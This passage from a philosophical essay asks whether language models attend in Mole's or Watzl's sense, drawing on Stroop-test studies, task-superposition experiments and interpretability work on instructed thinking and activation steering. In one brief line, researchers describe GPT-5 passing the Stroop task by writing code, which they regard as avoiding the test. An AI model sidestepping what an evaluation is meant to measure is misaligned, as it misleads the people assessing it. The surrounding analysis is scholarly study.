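Millière and Buckner warn that a model may pass a test but fail after a trivial change to the question. They recommend combining new test questions with studies of the mechanism inside the model. By that standard, the reuse of the last-digit path is better evidence of understanding than a correct answer. It is reasonable evidence that the model has some of the understanding of addition that Mole requires. It does not show that the model's resources are *cognitive* in Mole's sense, which would require a representation of 95 to put the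 model itself in a position to believe or wonder something about 95.

### Predicting or answering?

Unison followed automatically from describing the model's task as predicting the next token, but that description may be wrong. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that developers trained a model to predict tokens, that predicting tokens is all it does. This inference treats the aim of the training as a complete description of the trained model. It also leaves out later training, in which developers use example conversations and human rankings of replies to make the model a helpful conversational partner.

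Mole identifies an agent's task by how the agent would typically describe its goal. Someone who gives a tourist directions has to move their tongue, but they would say they are giving directions. Likewise, predicting tokens may be something a chatbot does to carry out its task, rather than the task itself.

Suppose instead that the task is to answer a question. A user pastes in a magazine page that includes a recipe for Dover sole, a kind of fish, and asks where the ferry from Dover goes. Some heads may bring information about fish to the position where the model produces the answer. This could help with prediction in general, since "sole" often follows "Dover", but it doesn't help answer the question.

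It may also take up a resource the model could have used to answer the question. Each head has only one set of weights for each position, so the more weight it puts on "sole", the less it has left for "ferry". If the head could have helped with the answer, then on Mole's theory the model is not giving the question its full attention, even if it still produces "Calais". Similarly, the proofreader with a song in mind caught every error without giving the proofreading full attention.

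The model can now lack unison, and researchers could look for cases where it does. But the same forward pass has unison if the task is predicting and lacks it if the task is answering, so researchers need a reason to choose one description of the task before they can decide whether the model has unison. They can usually ask people what they are trying to do. A chatbot's later training is a reason to describe it as answering, but it does not show that an understanding of answering guides what the model does.

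A single forward pass also produces only a very small part of most answers. Mole's amended definition would apply only if producing the token "The" were a smaller task that the model understands as a way of answering. It seems more like one pen stroke in a handwritten letter, which the writer makes without treating it as a task of its own. If so, a forward pass is usually too short to be attentive or inattentive by itself, and it makes more sense to ask Mole's questions about a whole reply.

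### Models with few attention layers or none

Some capable language models use few attention layers. The largest model in Nvidia's *Nemotron-H* (2025) has 56 billion parameters, and only 10 of its 118 layers are attention layers. Many of the others are Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text from token to token. Nvidia's researchers found that the Nemotron-H models were at least as accurate as transformers of similar size, including Llama-3.1-70B.

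RWKV-7, introduced by Bo Peng and colleagues in 2025, has no attention layers and relies entirely on a running summary. The version with 2.9 billion parameters matched the best models of about its size on English tests and set a record for that size on multilingual tests. It is small by current standards, but it can continue a text or answer a question.

On Mole's theory, this difference in design doesn't affect whether a model attends. If attention is a manner of performing a task, as Mole and Henry hold, it requires no particular process. Two models both attend to a task if they understand it and none of their resources that could help with it are busy with something else, even if only one model has attention layers.

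Attention layers could still help produce unison. Mole suggests that working memory has a special role in human attention because it tends to recruit other resources to whatever task it serves. The psychologist Nilli Lavie and colleagues found that irrelevant things distract people more easily when their working memory is occupied. By carrying information between positions, attention layers might likewise help the rest of a transformer work on a single task. The running summary in RWKV-7 could have the same role.

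Watzl's theory does not require attention layers either, since other mechanisms could order mental states by priority. But a model's design may affect what sort of order it could have. For Watzl, low-priority states remain part of the order. A standard transformer keeps information from every earlier position, so a word with little weight now can have a lot when the model produces the next token. A running summary has a fixed size and is more like a filter, because the model cannot recover what the summary has dropped without reading the text again.

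The summary, however, is a single state that the model revises as each token arrives, which makes it more like one order that changes over time than a transformer's many separate sets of weights are. Neither design turns the things it orders into states of a subject, so on Watzl's theory attention layers alone do not bring a model closer to attending.

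## Language models given competing tasks

A single forward pass is usually too short for Mole's questions, but a whole reply is long enough for something to interfere with what the model is doing. Psychologists often study attention by creating such interference, as in the Stroop test, where a word interferes with naming the colour it is printed in. Researchers have begun to do the same with language models. In experiments on *task superposition*, a single prompt contains examples of several tasks.

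### The Stroop test in people

People take longer to name the ink colour of the word "red" when the ink is blue than when it is red, and they sometimes say the word instead. J. Ridley Stroop published experiments on this in 1935. A conflicting ink colour has little effect on reading the word.

The usual explanation is that adults have read so much that reading is automatic, so to name the ink they must hold back the word that comes to mind first. Psychologists call the ability to do this executive control, and most people are good at it. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares language models with people on 13 psychological tasks, uses data from 521 people who took the Stroop test. These people got 97.6 percent of answers right when the word matched the ink and 92.5 percent when the two conflicted.

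### Longer lists, more mistakes

Suketu Patel and Jin Fan of the City University of New York, with Hongbin Wang, gave the test to language models. An early summary appeared in Patel, Wang and Fan's *Supplementary Materials* (2025), and PNAS Nexus published the full article, *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, in 2026. The main tests used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models of 2024. Each model saw an image of a list of one to forty words and had to read the words or name their ink colours. Some lists had only words that matched their ink, some had only words that conflicted with it, and some mixed the two. Other lists contained ordinary office words or strings of Xs.

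With five conflicting words, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly. Its accuracy fell to 57 percent with ten words and 15 percent with forty, according to the PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test*. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 percent with twenty words and 24 percent with forty. In the mixed lists, accuracy on the conflicting words dropped to nearly zero. People stay about 95 percent accurate in tests lasting up to an hour.

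The article's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes the models' accuracy on matching words as excellent and their word reading as near-perfect. Accuracy on matching words is weak evidence that the models can name ink colours, because a model that reads "red" in red ink gives the right answer without using the colour. The strings of Xs are a better control. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that the models named the colours of the Xs almost perfectly. They could therefore identify the ink colours and keep their place in a list, but on long lists of conflicting words they read out the words instead of naming the colours.

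Patel attributes these results to transformers' lack of a separate mechanism for executive control. A person can keep the rule "name the colour" in mind and suppress the word from the start, whereas attention layers can only reduce the word's influence. This fits the fact that attention weights never reach zero. But they don't reach zero on short lists either, where GPT-4o did well, so this does not explain why length matters so much. The study also tested only transformers, and a model without attention layers might fail in the same way. The abstract calls transformers "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts, but Patel told Dolan that more training would probably let them handle longer lists reliably. Patel would consider that a task-specific skill, not a general form of control.

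In September 2025 the team ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvements. GPT-5 could do the task perfectly when it wrote and ran code to identify the colours. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision so they can't read the words. There seem to be no published results on this task for the leading models of 2026, which may do much better.

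Other studies suggest that the difficulty is common but not universal. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 108 models that take both images and text, and found them more accurate on matching words than on conflicting ones. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, used images of just two words, and two of the 13 models named every colour correctly.

Hou and colleagues removed the visual part of the test by giving 54 models a written colour word with a separate written label for its colour, and asking for the label. Accuracy was 92.6 percent when the two matched and 55.5 percent when they conflicted, so poor colour vision cannot fully explain the effect of conflict. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate by only about 4 percentage points more than it does in people, and with so few models the real difference could be zero.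 The comparison is also rough because no people took the written version.

### When is a mistake a sign of inattention?

A mistake is a sign of inattention only if the person had the skill to avoid it. A colour-blind person, for example, can concentrate hard on naming ink colours and still get many wrong. GPT-4o and Claude could name colours when no word competed, so they did not simply lack the skill. But a model might register colour well enough to name the ink of a string of Xs, but too weakly to name it when a word competes.

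*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of weakness in CLIP, a program that scores how well a sentence fits an image. Shown a colour word in ink of a different colour, CLIP chose the sentence that correctly named the word 97.8 percent of the time, but chose the one that correctly named the ink colour only 20 percent of the time. CLIP's internal activity patterns for words were about twice as strong as those for ink colours, and the colour patterns were much harder to tell apart. When the researchers replaced the colour words with nonsense such as "GRIV", CLIP's answers matched the ink 78 percent of the time.

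CLIP converts an image into numbers without using the accompanying sentence, so a question about ink cannot make it process the ink more fully. It still makes typical Stroop mistakes, which cannot be lapses of attention to the task because no task guides how it handles the image. The same pattern of mistakes in a language model is therefore weak evidence that its attention lapsed.

Research on people suggests the same. *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020) describes the reverse Stroop effect. After people practise naming ink colours extensively, conflicting words interfere less with their colour naming, but the ink colours start to interfere with their reading. The practice is unlikely to have made them inattentive readers. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* reports that the size of a person's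 Stroop effect is related to how quickly their brain responds to words and colours when they are only looking at them. Some of what looks like poor control may therefore be a difference in speed.

A model may also misunderstand the question. Teker and colleagues asked most of their models "What color is the word in this image?", which could mean either the ink or the colour that the word names. When they tried other wordings with Qwen2-VL-7B, its accuracy on conflicting words ranged from 24 to 97 percent. Its parameters were the same throughout, so a low score with one wording is weak evidence of what it can do. Patel and colleagues found that a model can also recognise the test and still make mistakes. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten conflicting words with no instructions, and it identified the Stroop test but named only seven of the ten colours correctly.

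Correct answers are not a reliable sign of full attention either. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told models that "doctor" meant "forest" and then asked for a word related to "doctor". The familiar answer would be "hospital". For comparison, Wang gave the same definition to words with no strong associations, such as "class". Averaged over many items, each of the 11 models leaned less towards the new meaning when the redefined word had strong associations. In the "doctor" example, one small model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, rated "forest" about 17 million times as likely as "hospital" with the neutral words, but only about 3,000 times as likely with "doctor". It still strongly favoured "forest", so counting only mistakes would not have revealed the interference.

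Better evidence would come from changing something inside a model and seeing which abilities suffer. Hu did this with a 4-billion-parameter model by switching off a group of internal features that were more active after a word conflicted with its ink. When the first of two words matched its ink and the second did not, mistakes on the second rose from 17.5 to 59.2 percent. When both words conflicted with their ink, mistakes on the second rose from 2.5 to 20.8 percent. Results for matching words were almost unchanged. This suggests that something in the model normally helps keep the word from interfering with its answer.

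However, the model could have got the matching words right by reading them, so the result does not show that its colour naming was intact. Strings of Xs would have tested that. Switching off the features may also have damaged more than the model's control over reading, because they are active in many other contexts and without them the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of naming a colour.

### Does reading use what colour naming needs?

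Mole's rule for divided attention is that two tasks can both have full attention only if no shared resource is being used for just one of them. In the Stroop test, the person is not trying to read, so reading may not count as a second task. Either way, whether colour naming has full attention depends on whether reading occupies a resource that could have served colour naming. Answering this question for language models requires applying Mole's conditions to the experiments.

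TechRadar quotes the article as reporting that both models did worse with conflicting words than with matching or neutral ones. If reading itself took up something that colour naming needs, a neutral office word like "desk" should do about as much harm as "red", because the model reads both. The problem therefore seems to be the competing answer, not the reading. In that case, a model may make a Stroop mistake even while its resources are serving the task. Mole's theory allows for this, since someone can give a task full attention and still get it wrong.

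Mole could reply that "red" engages whatever selects the name of a colour, while "desk" does not. Hu's study gives this some support, because the features for the word RED and for red ink partly overlapped. If the model needs the same machinery for both, the word may be occupying a resource that the model needs to name the ink. But a feature that represents red could not have helped the model name blue ink, so the overlap does not show that the word occupied anything useful for the task. Stronger evidence would be a single component that selects colour names from both words and inks, and that handles the ink less well while it is handling the word.

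Even then, it is unclear whether such a component is serving the task. One could describe it as naming the ink from the wrong information or as reading the word. "Serving" a task cannot mean succeeding at it, because people can make mistakes while paying attention. Mole's definition therefore needs a test of what a resource is doing that does not rely on the outcome alone.

The long lists are a clearer case. A model that reads out word after word has in effect switched tasks, and nearly everything that could help it name colours is now helping it read. On Mole's theory, it is not attending to colour naming and, if it has tasks at all, may be giving its full attention to reading.

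A model's earlier answers could make such a change more likely. After a few slips, they include several examples of reading, and the model may follow that pattern. Researchers could test this by correcting each slip before the model goes on. If accuracy then stayed high on a list of forty words, this would suggest that the model has more trouble recovering from a mistake than resisting any one word.

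### Is the wrong state on top?

On Watzl's theory, someone who attentively names the ink colour of a word continues to prioritise seeing the colour over reading the word. The word is salient, so reading it tends to take priority, but the person's intention to name the colour counteracts this. A Stroop mistake could happen because the word's salience outweighs that intention.

Patel describes the models' failure in similar terms, saying that they lack a way for a goal to enforce "priority among competing representations". But in a language model, these representations may not be states of a subject, which Watzl's theory requires them to be. The experiments measure how much the word and the ink influence the answer, and even in people, that influence is different from priority. Someone may concentrate on the blue of the ink, so that seeing the colour has priority, and still say "red" because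 habit controls their speech. So mistakes don't directly reveal the order of priority in either people or models.

Watzl's theory also requires the subject to regulate the order of priorities, and there is some evidence that models do something similar. People usually handle a conflicting word better if the word before it also conflicted. Hu found the same effect in 12 of 13 models, which gave the correct colour for the second word a higher probability when the first word had also conflicted. The exception was one of the two models that never made a mistake. A model that adjusts to conflict within a reply comes closer to regulating priorities than one that treats every word alike. But Hu warns that the first conflict might just make the instructions clearer.

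### Several tasks in one forward pass

Language models can learn what to do from examples in the prompt. After a few lines such as "11 + 26 → 37", a model will usually complete "91 + 83 →" with the sum. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, studied what happens when the examples come from several tasks. In one experiment, the model had to complete a new sum after a prompt containing 80 solved sums in random order, 20 with the answer in figures and 20 each with the answer in English, French and Spanish.

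Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers to "91 + 83 →" probabilities of about 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11, leaving about 2 percent for everything else. Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition, because one forward pass produces answers to several tasks. They tested Llama-3, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 on four sets of tasks, with 100 prompts per set. In every set, at least two tasks typically received a substantial probability. The models did not exactly follow the proportions of the examples. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured naming a country's capital over naming its continent or writing its name in upper case. When the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word, all three models gave the last letter almost no probability.

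They also trained a small model from scratch on prompts that each contained only one task, such as copying the second of eight characters or copying the sixth. When they then gave it prompts that mixed equal numbers of examples of those two tasks, it gave each task's answer a probability of about 0.5. So a model can respond in this way without being trained on mixed prompts.

To see how this works, the researchers looked for *task vectors*, patterns of activity that encode which task the examples call for. In Llama-3 8B, a prompt with two tasks produced a pattern roughly on a line between the patterns for each task alone. The researchers then created a similar blend and inserted it into the model as it processed a new question without examples. The model again gave both answers some probability, but it gave more to irrelevant answers than it did with a real mixed prompt, so blending explains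 only part of the effect.

The superposition usually ends once the model has produced the first token of an answer, and the model then continues with only one task. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse". If the answer starts in French, for instance, the rest will normally be in French too.

### Several tasks, or one guess?

Suppose a quiz contestant does not know whether the host wants an answer in French or Spanish. The contestant might work out both, but still has only one task, which is to give the answer the host wants. A model completing a mixed list may likewise have only one task, even though it has to compute several answers because any of them could come next.

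Xiong and colleagues offer a formula that fits this description:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The probability of an output is calculated by multiplying its probability on each possible task by the probability that the prompt calls for that task, then adding the results. The paper describes this as an oversimplification, but a formula for uncertainty about which task comes next would look the same.

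Later work also treats the mixture as a kind of uncertainty. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer's predictions closely followed those of an ideal statistician weighing which family of problems the examples come from. The transformer identified the right family after a few examples. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) finds that a model blends its task vectors in proportions that track the probability of each task given the examples. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), researchers moved a task vector from one sequence to another, and the model applied the first sequence's task to the second sequence's input.

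These later experiments concern models that work out which task a set of examples comes from. In Xiong's mixed prompts, no single task fits all the examples. A statistician who was sure that there was only one task, and that the other examples were errors, would assign almost all the probability to whichever task had clearly more examples. The small model's probabilities instead roughly followed the proportions of the examples, as if each new line might belong to either task. This still looks like one task, predicting the next line of a mixed list.

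If so, Mole's rule for divided attention does not apply. All the computations serve the one task, so the model has unison as easily as when it predicts any other token. The generation collapse supports this reading. Someone doing two tasks normally tries to finish both, but the model drops the other tasks as soon as the first token shows which answer it is giving.

If one insists that the tasks are separate, applying the rule has a mixed result. The answer in every language requires adding 91 and 83 to get 174, so the parts of the model that do the sum can serve all the tasks by doing one thing. Choosing the French words serves only the French task. Whether this divides the model's attention depends on whether the parts that produce French could also have helped with Spanish, which the experiments do not show.

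The blended task vector, halfway between the vectors for "copy the first number" and "copy the second", serves both tasks equally. Under Mole's definition, whether a task has full attention depends only on whether any resource is being used for something irrelevant to it, so both tasks could have full attention here. Yet the blended vector serves each task worse than that task's own vector would, and Mole's definition does not take this into account.

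On Watzl's theory, the alternatives are several states at the top of one order, or separate, unconnected orders. Separate orders are fairly easy to rule out, because the answers share a total probability of 1 and all rank above the same irrelevant answers. Watzl thinks that this kind of link joins several top states in one system. If the model gives two answers equal probability, the closest counterpart in Watzl's theory is two states that share the top. With probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11, only one answer is at the top. But an answer's probability is not a mental state, and the tasks are blended in one vector, which suggests that there may not be several states to rank.

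Even if the tasks have an order of priority, the model does not set it. Suppose the French task has a probability of 0.11 and the first token of the answer is French. French is then in effect the only task left. It rose to the top because the small program that picks tokens drew it by chance, but on Watzl's theory attending requires the subject to guide the change.

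## Language models told what to think about while writing

Most of the evidence from the Stroop test and the mixed prompts comes from a model's answers, so it shows what influenced an answer better than what had priority. Experiments on instructed thinking avoid this problem by having a model copy a sentence while following an instruction to think about something unrelated. As long as the model copies correctly, only its internal activity can vary with the instruction, much as a person copying out an address can think about lunch without changing what they write. Watzl holds that attention can shift while everything a person does stays the same, so these experiments bear more directly on the priority structure theory than tests of performance do.

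### Copying a sentence while thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes the original experiment, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. Lindsey instructed the model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and to write nothing else. In another version, the instruction was *not* to think about aquariums.

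To measure the effect, Lindsey needs a pattern of activity that stands for aquariums. The model reads "Tell me about aquariums", and Lindsey records its activity just before it replies and subtracts the average activity for other words. The result is a list of numbers, *c*, called a concept vector. While the model copies the sentence, Lindsey compares *c* with the model's activity *a* at each token:

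cosine similarity = (*a* · *c*) / (|*a*| × |*c*|)

Here *a* · *c* is the same sum of products that an attention head uses to compare a key with a query, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. If *a* is (3, 4) and *c* is (1, 0), the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. All of them represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it a little more strongly than normal when told not to. The gap between the two instructions was usually larger in older and less capable models, and it appeared mainly in the second half of the layers.

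In the older models, the representation was still present in the last layer, where the model selects its next token. Lindsey calls this a "motor impulse", as if the model were close to saying the word. In Opus 4.1 the representation was "silent", meaning it faded before the last layer.

Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling it to. It made little or no difference whether the prompt contained "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", so the effect doesn't come just from whether a remark about the word is positive or negative. But both remarks mention aquariums, so the comparison can't show what effect mentioning the word has by itself.

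### Replications in 2026

*Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* (2026) repeats the experiment on a Google model with Lindsey's 50 words and 50 sentences, and adds a prompt that never mentions the word. By Lindsey's measure, the effect was consistent but small, and the similarity nearly always stayed within the normal range for unrelated words. A different measure gave a much clearer result. For a sample of words and sentences, a program called a decoder described the model's internal activity at each token in ordinary language. Another language model then scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the word.

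| Instruction | Average score per token | Average of the highest score in each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the word | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the word | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| No mention of the word | 0.04 | 0.2 |

*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* (2026) reports the same gap between the two instructions in 14 open models, ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size.

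*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models for finer control. When the prompt asked for thinking at an intensity of 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, the representation usually grew with the number requested. Models could also concentrate it at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, most reliably at the end. None could confine it to a particular layer. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.059 and 0.538, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored highest.

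Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens estimates how much a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to say each word, now or later, averaged over many texts. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and the lens ranked "orange" first in a range of layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

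When a model was told to ignore something, it still appeared in the lens, though less than when the model was told to focus on it. Without any instruction, it almost never appeared. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to people thinking of a white bear because they were told not to. They also found that merely mentioning an idea could make it appear almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, a possibility that Lindsey's comparison left open.

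### Raising a score and recovering from a push

In neurofeedback, people watch a reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. They showed a model sentences with labels calculated from its own activity, and the model could then write a new sentence to match a given label. It learned to do this from the examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. Aoki and colleagues objected that the model might only have learned which kinds of sentence go with which label.

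Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. A model wrote a sentence, received a score based on its internal activity, and tried to raise or lower the score over 20 turns. The experiment used 42 different scores, most of them hard to guess from the text. Compared with sessions with random feedback, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while three other models stayed within a point of zero. However, when one of the two successful models wrote sentences for another model to process, it moved that model's scores by similar amounts, so choosing suitable sentences was apparently enough to produce the effect.

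The researchers then gave each of ten models a fixed sentence to repeat, so that only the model's processing could change. Seven showed no control. In the other three, scores differed by at most about 2 points between the instruction to raise them and the instruction to lower them.

This effect is weaker than that of telling a model to think about aquariums. One likely reason is that the aquarium instruction names an idea the model already represents, while most of the scores don't correspond to anything it has a word for. The failure matters little for Watzl's theory, because the priority order does not rank processes at that level.

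Researchers can also divert a model by adding a pattern for some topic to its activity while it runs, which they call steering. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named an added pattern about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey recorded no false alarms in 100 trials with no added pattern. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test with large open models and found that the models can detect that something is unusual even when they cannot reliably identify it.

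Some models also notice steering and return to what they were doing, according to 2026 work by McKenzie and colleagues that Baldelli and colleagues cite. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (2026), Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues likewise say the largest models can shift their attention when there is noise in their internal activity. They consider this an emerging form of control over attention.

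Lindsey points out that a steered model may recognise its obsession from a few sentences of its own text. A model that recovers only after writing about the wrong topic could therefore just be correcting what it has read. Recovery before the topic appeared in the text would be better evidence that the model regulates its internal activity.

### Is a stronger representation a higher priority?

Nobody designed these experiments to test Watzl's theory, so one has to use the theory's conditions to work out what the results show. Normandale and colleagues come closest to applying the theory to machines. They cite both Mole and Watzl to support treating attention as a changing order of priorities, and want researchers to look for a model's own representation of such an order. Their proposal fits Watzl's theory better than Mole's, which requires no order, but it leaves open whether the things in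 the order are mental states.

A representation can also become stronger without gaining priority, just as a saxophone can get louder while the listener attends to the piano. Priority is a relation between states, but Lindsey's measure compares aquariums with other unrelated words, not with the sentence the model is copying. It therefore doesn't show whether the model gave aquariums higher, equal or much lower priority than the sentence.

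Lindsey's measure also does not single out activity that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors of the same kind into a part that the Jacobian lens picks up and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of a vector's variance. They then had Claude silently choose something, such as a sport, and tried to change its choice by swapping one part or the other. Swapping the lens part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. A rise in Lindsey's measure could therefore come largely from activity that has little effect on what the model can report.

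Part of the effect may just be that the model is getting ready to write the word. In Gemma, the named idea was strongest after words such as "the" and "of", where it could plausibly come next. For instance, "They watched the" could continue with "blood". In four cases out of 2,500, Gemma was told not to think about a word and avoided writing it too, even though the sentence it was given contained it. It turned "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" into "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." Four cases are very few, but they suggest that the model does not clearly separate thinking about bread from writing "bread".

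The silent calculation is better evidence of something like thinking, because Claude reached "seven" without anyone mentioning it. But an instruction to calculate or think about aquariums gives the model something new to represent, whereas the student who turned from the letter to the radio only reordered existing mental states.

A better test would ask a model to keep both aquariums and volcanoes in mind while concentrating first on one and then on the other. If it could still report both while the balance between them changed, that would look much more like a shift of priority. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache propose a related test of whether two ideas interfere when a model holds them at once. According to their commentary, further analyses at Anthropic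 indicate that the activity picked up by the lens contains about six coherent ideas at a time. This at least separates a few ideas from everything else the model represents, and two levels are enough for Watzl's theory.

### Regulating or responding

Lindsey suggests that the model might follow the instruction simply by marking the tokens of the sentence as worth attending to, so that certain attention heads respond to them more strongly. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* favours this explanation because even a model with 270 million parameters shows the effect, and such a small model is unlikely to be monitoring its own thoughts.

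On Watzl's theory, a simple mechanism can produce attention, since insects probably have it. Attention can also be guided by someone else's instruction, as when a psychologist tells people which of two voices to repeat. But the instruction must work through the subject's own states, such as an intention to comply, rather than produce its effect directly, as a tap below the knee makes the leg kick.

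There is some evidence of an intermediate state that acts as an intention. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages that implied a country without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. They asked Claude to name either that country or a different one. Dehaene and Naccache report that erasing the representation of France in the earlier of the layers where the lens works barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made Claude roughly five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. So Claude was using a representation of France to avoid giving the obvious answer, much as people do in the Stroop test.

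When Claude failed to suppress a thought, the lens sometimes showed the word "damn". Dehaene and Naccache take this as a preliminary sign of self-monitoring, though the word could also appear just because it often follows failures in the texts Claude learned from.

These results make it hard to argue that the model merely echoes the prompt. But they don't show the flexibility that Watzl considers the purpose of attention, because nothing happens during the copying that could give the model a reason to change its priorities. A hungry walker notices cafés without anyone suggesting it, while the copying model changes what it represents only in response to the prompt, even if it can wait until the end of the sentence when instructed to.

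### Whose thought is it?

On Watzl's theory, even a well-regulated order is attention only if it ranks a subject's mental states. Millière and Buckner point out that a genuine representation must carry information, affect what the model does, and be capable of being wrong. Claude's silent sum could meet these conditions, since it might wrongly have come to eight. The thought of aquariums is a harder case, because it may fade before it affects anything. But when Gurnee and colleagues added a pattern for lightning, Claude reported lightning when asked what it detected and did not write the word elsewhere. A silent pattern can therefore be available for use even when the model isn't using it.

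Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue that language models have beliefs and intentions, which is a much stronger claim than that they have representations. As Millière and Buckner explain, the argument starts from how people talk, since they say quite literally that chatbots answer questions. Answering makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that a model answers, we are justified in crediting it with both. By the same reasoning, a model that follows an instruction to think about aquariums intends to do so. But in the copying experiments, nothing in the text shows that the model is following the instruction, so the argument also needs evidence from inside the model.

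Gurnee and colleagues supply some of that evidence. They argue that the representations their lens finds work like a global workspace, because the model can report them, hold them in mind and reason with them, while most of its activity doesn't involve them. This resembles Watzl's distinction between what a person thinks and what groups of neurons do. It also separates the silent "seven" from the two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, which the model could not describe. Dehaene and Naccache go further. They hold that information entering such a workspace is the same thing as the system being conscious of it, and that Claude has many of the ingredients.

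Others doubt that these representations amount to a mind. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) accept that language models have internal representations, but question whether these are beliefs in the ordinary sense, because a model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt. Patrick Butlin (2025) accepts that many language-model agents really are agents, but argues that desires require a coherent set of learned goals, whereas designers specify the goals of most such agents. Dehaene and Naccache themselves note that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and think it probably lacks a sense of a continuing self.

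It is also possible that the thought belongs to a character. Developers train a chatbot to write the part of a helpful assistant, and Lindsey leaves open how far a model ties its internal states to that character rather than to the user or someone else in the text. A novelist can work out what a heroine is thinking without having her thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues found that later training fills the workspace with the assistant's reactions to what it reads, and that the model marks its replies as fictional when it plays anyone else. These findings are a reason to regard the assistant as the subject, if there is one, but a model that wrote the assistant very consistently, as a novelist writes a character, might produce similar evidence.

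David Chalmers (2025) proposes looking for states that resemble beliefs and desires in some respects but lack some of their human features. This approach fits Watzl's theory fairly well. The theory allows that insects may attend without beliefs or desires, so attention cannot require stable opinions or a sense of a continuing self, and objections based on their absence set too high a standard. The objection that models lack needs is more serious, as it was for ARCADIA, because a model copying a sentence has no evident need for anything. The workspace results make the case for mental states much stronger for Claude than for ARCADIA, but they do not settle it.

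### Mental states without experience

In another commentary, Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long call the workspace results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from research on their internal mechanisms. They add that being able to report and use information is different from having experiences, and they remain very uncertain whether models have any. Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. One reason they give is that transformers have no global workspace, a claim that Gurnee and colleagues now dispute. The workspace results are not evidence against the view that consciousness depends on being alive, which Millière and Buckner associate with Anil Seth and others.

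This uncertainty is less important for Watzl's theory than it may seem, because the theory allows for unconscious attention. A model with mental states but no experience could still attend, as long as it ordered those states by priority and regulated the order.

But its attention would be harder to recognise, because researchers could not use the centre and edge of its experience as a guide to its priorities. This is another reason to use a test with two competing ideas rather than measure how strong one idea is.

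Mole's theory likewise allows for attention without consciousness, but not without mental states, because cognitive resources have to bear on them.

### Does the extra thought break unison?

Suppose the model does have tasks and cognitive resources in Mole's sense. If its task is to copy the sentence, thinking about aquariums doesn't serve that task, and unison fails if the thought uses resources that could have helped with the copying. The copying errors suggest that this sometimes happens. Gemma 3 27B failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 attempts when told to think about a word, and in 4 of 2,500 when told not to. It usually erred by adding the word to the sentence, for instance by mentioning dust in a sentence about an antique vase.

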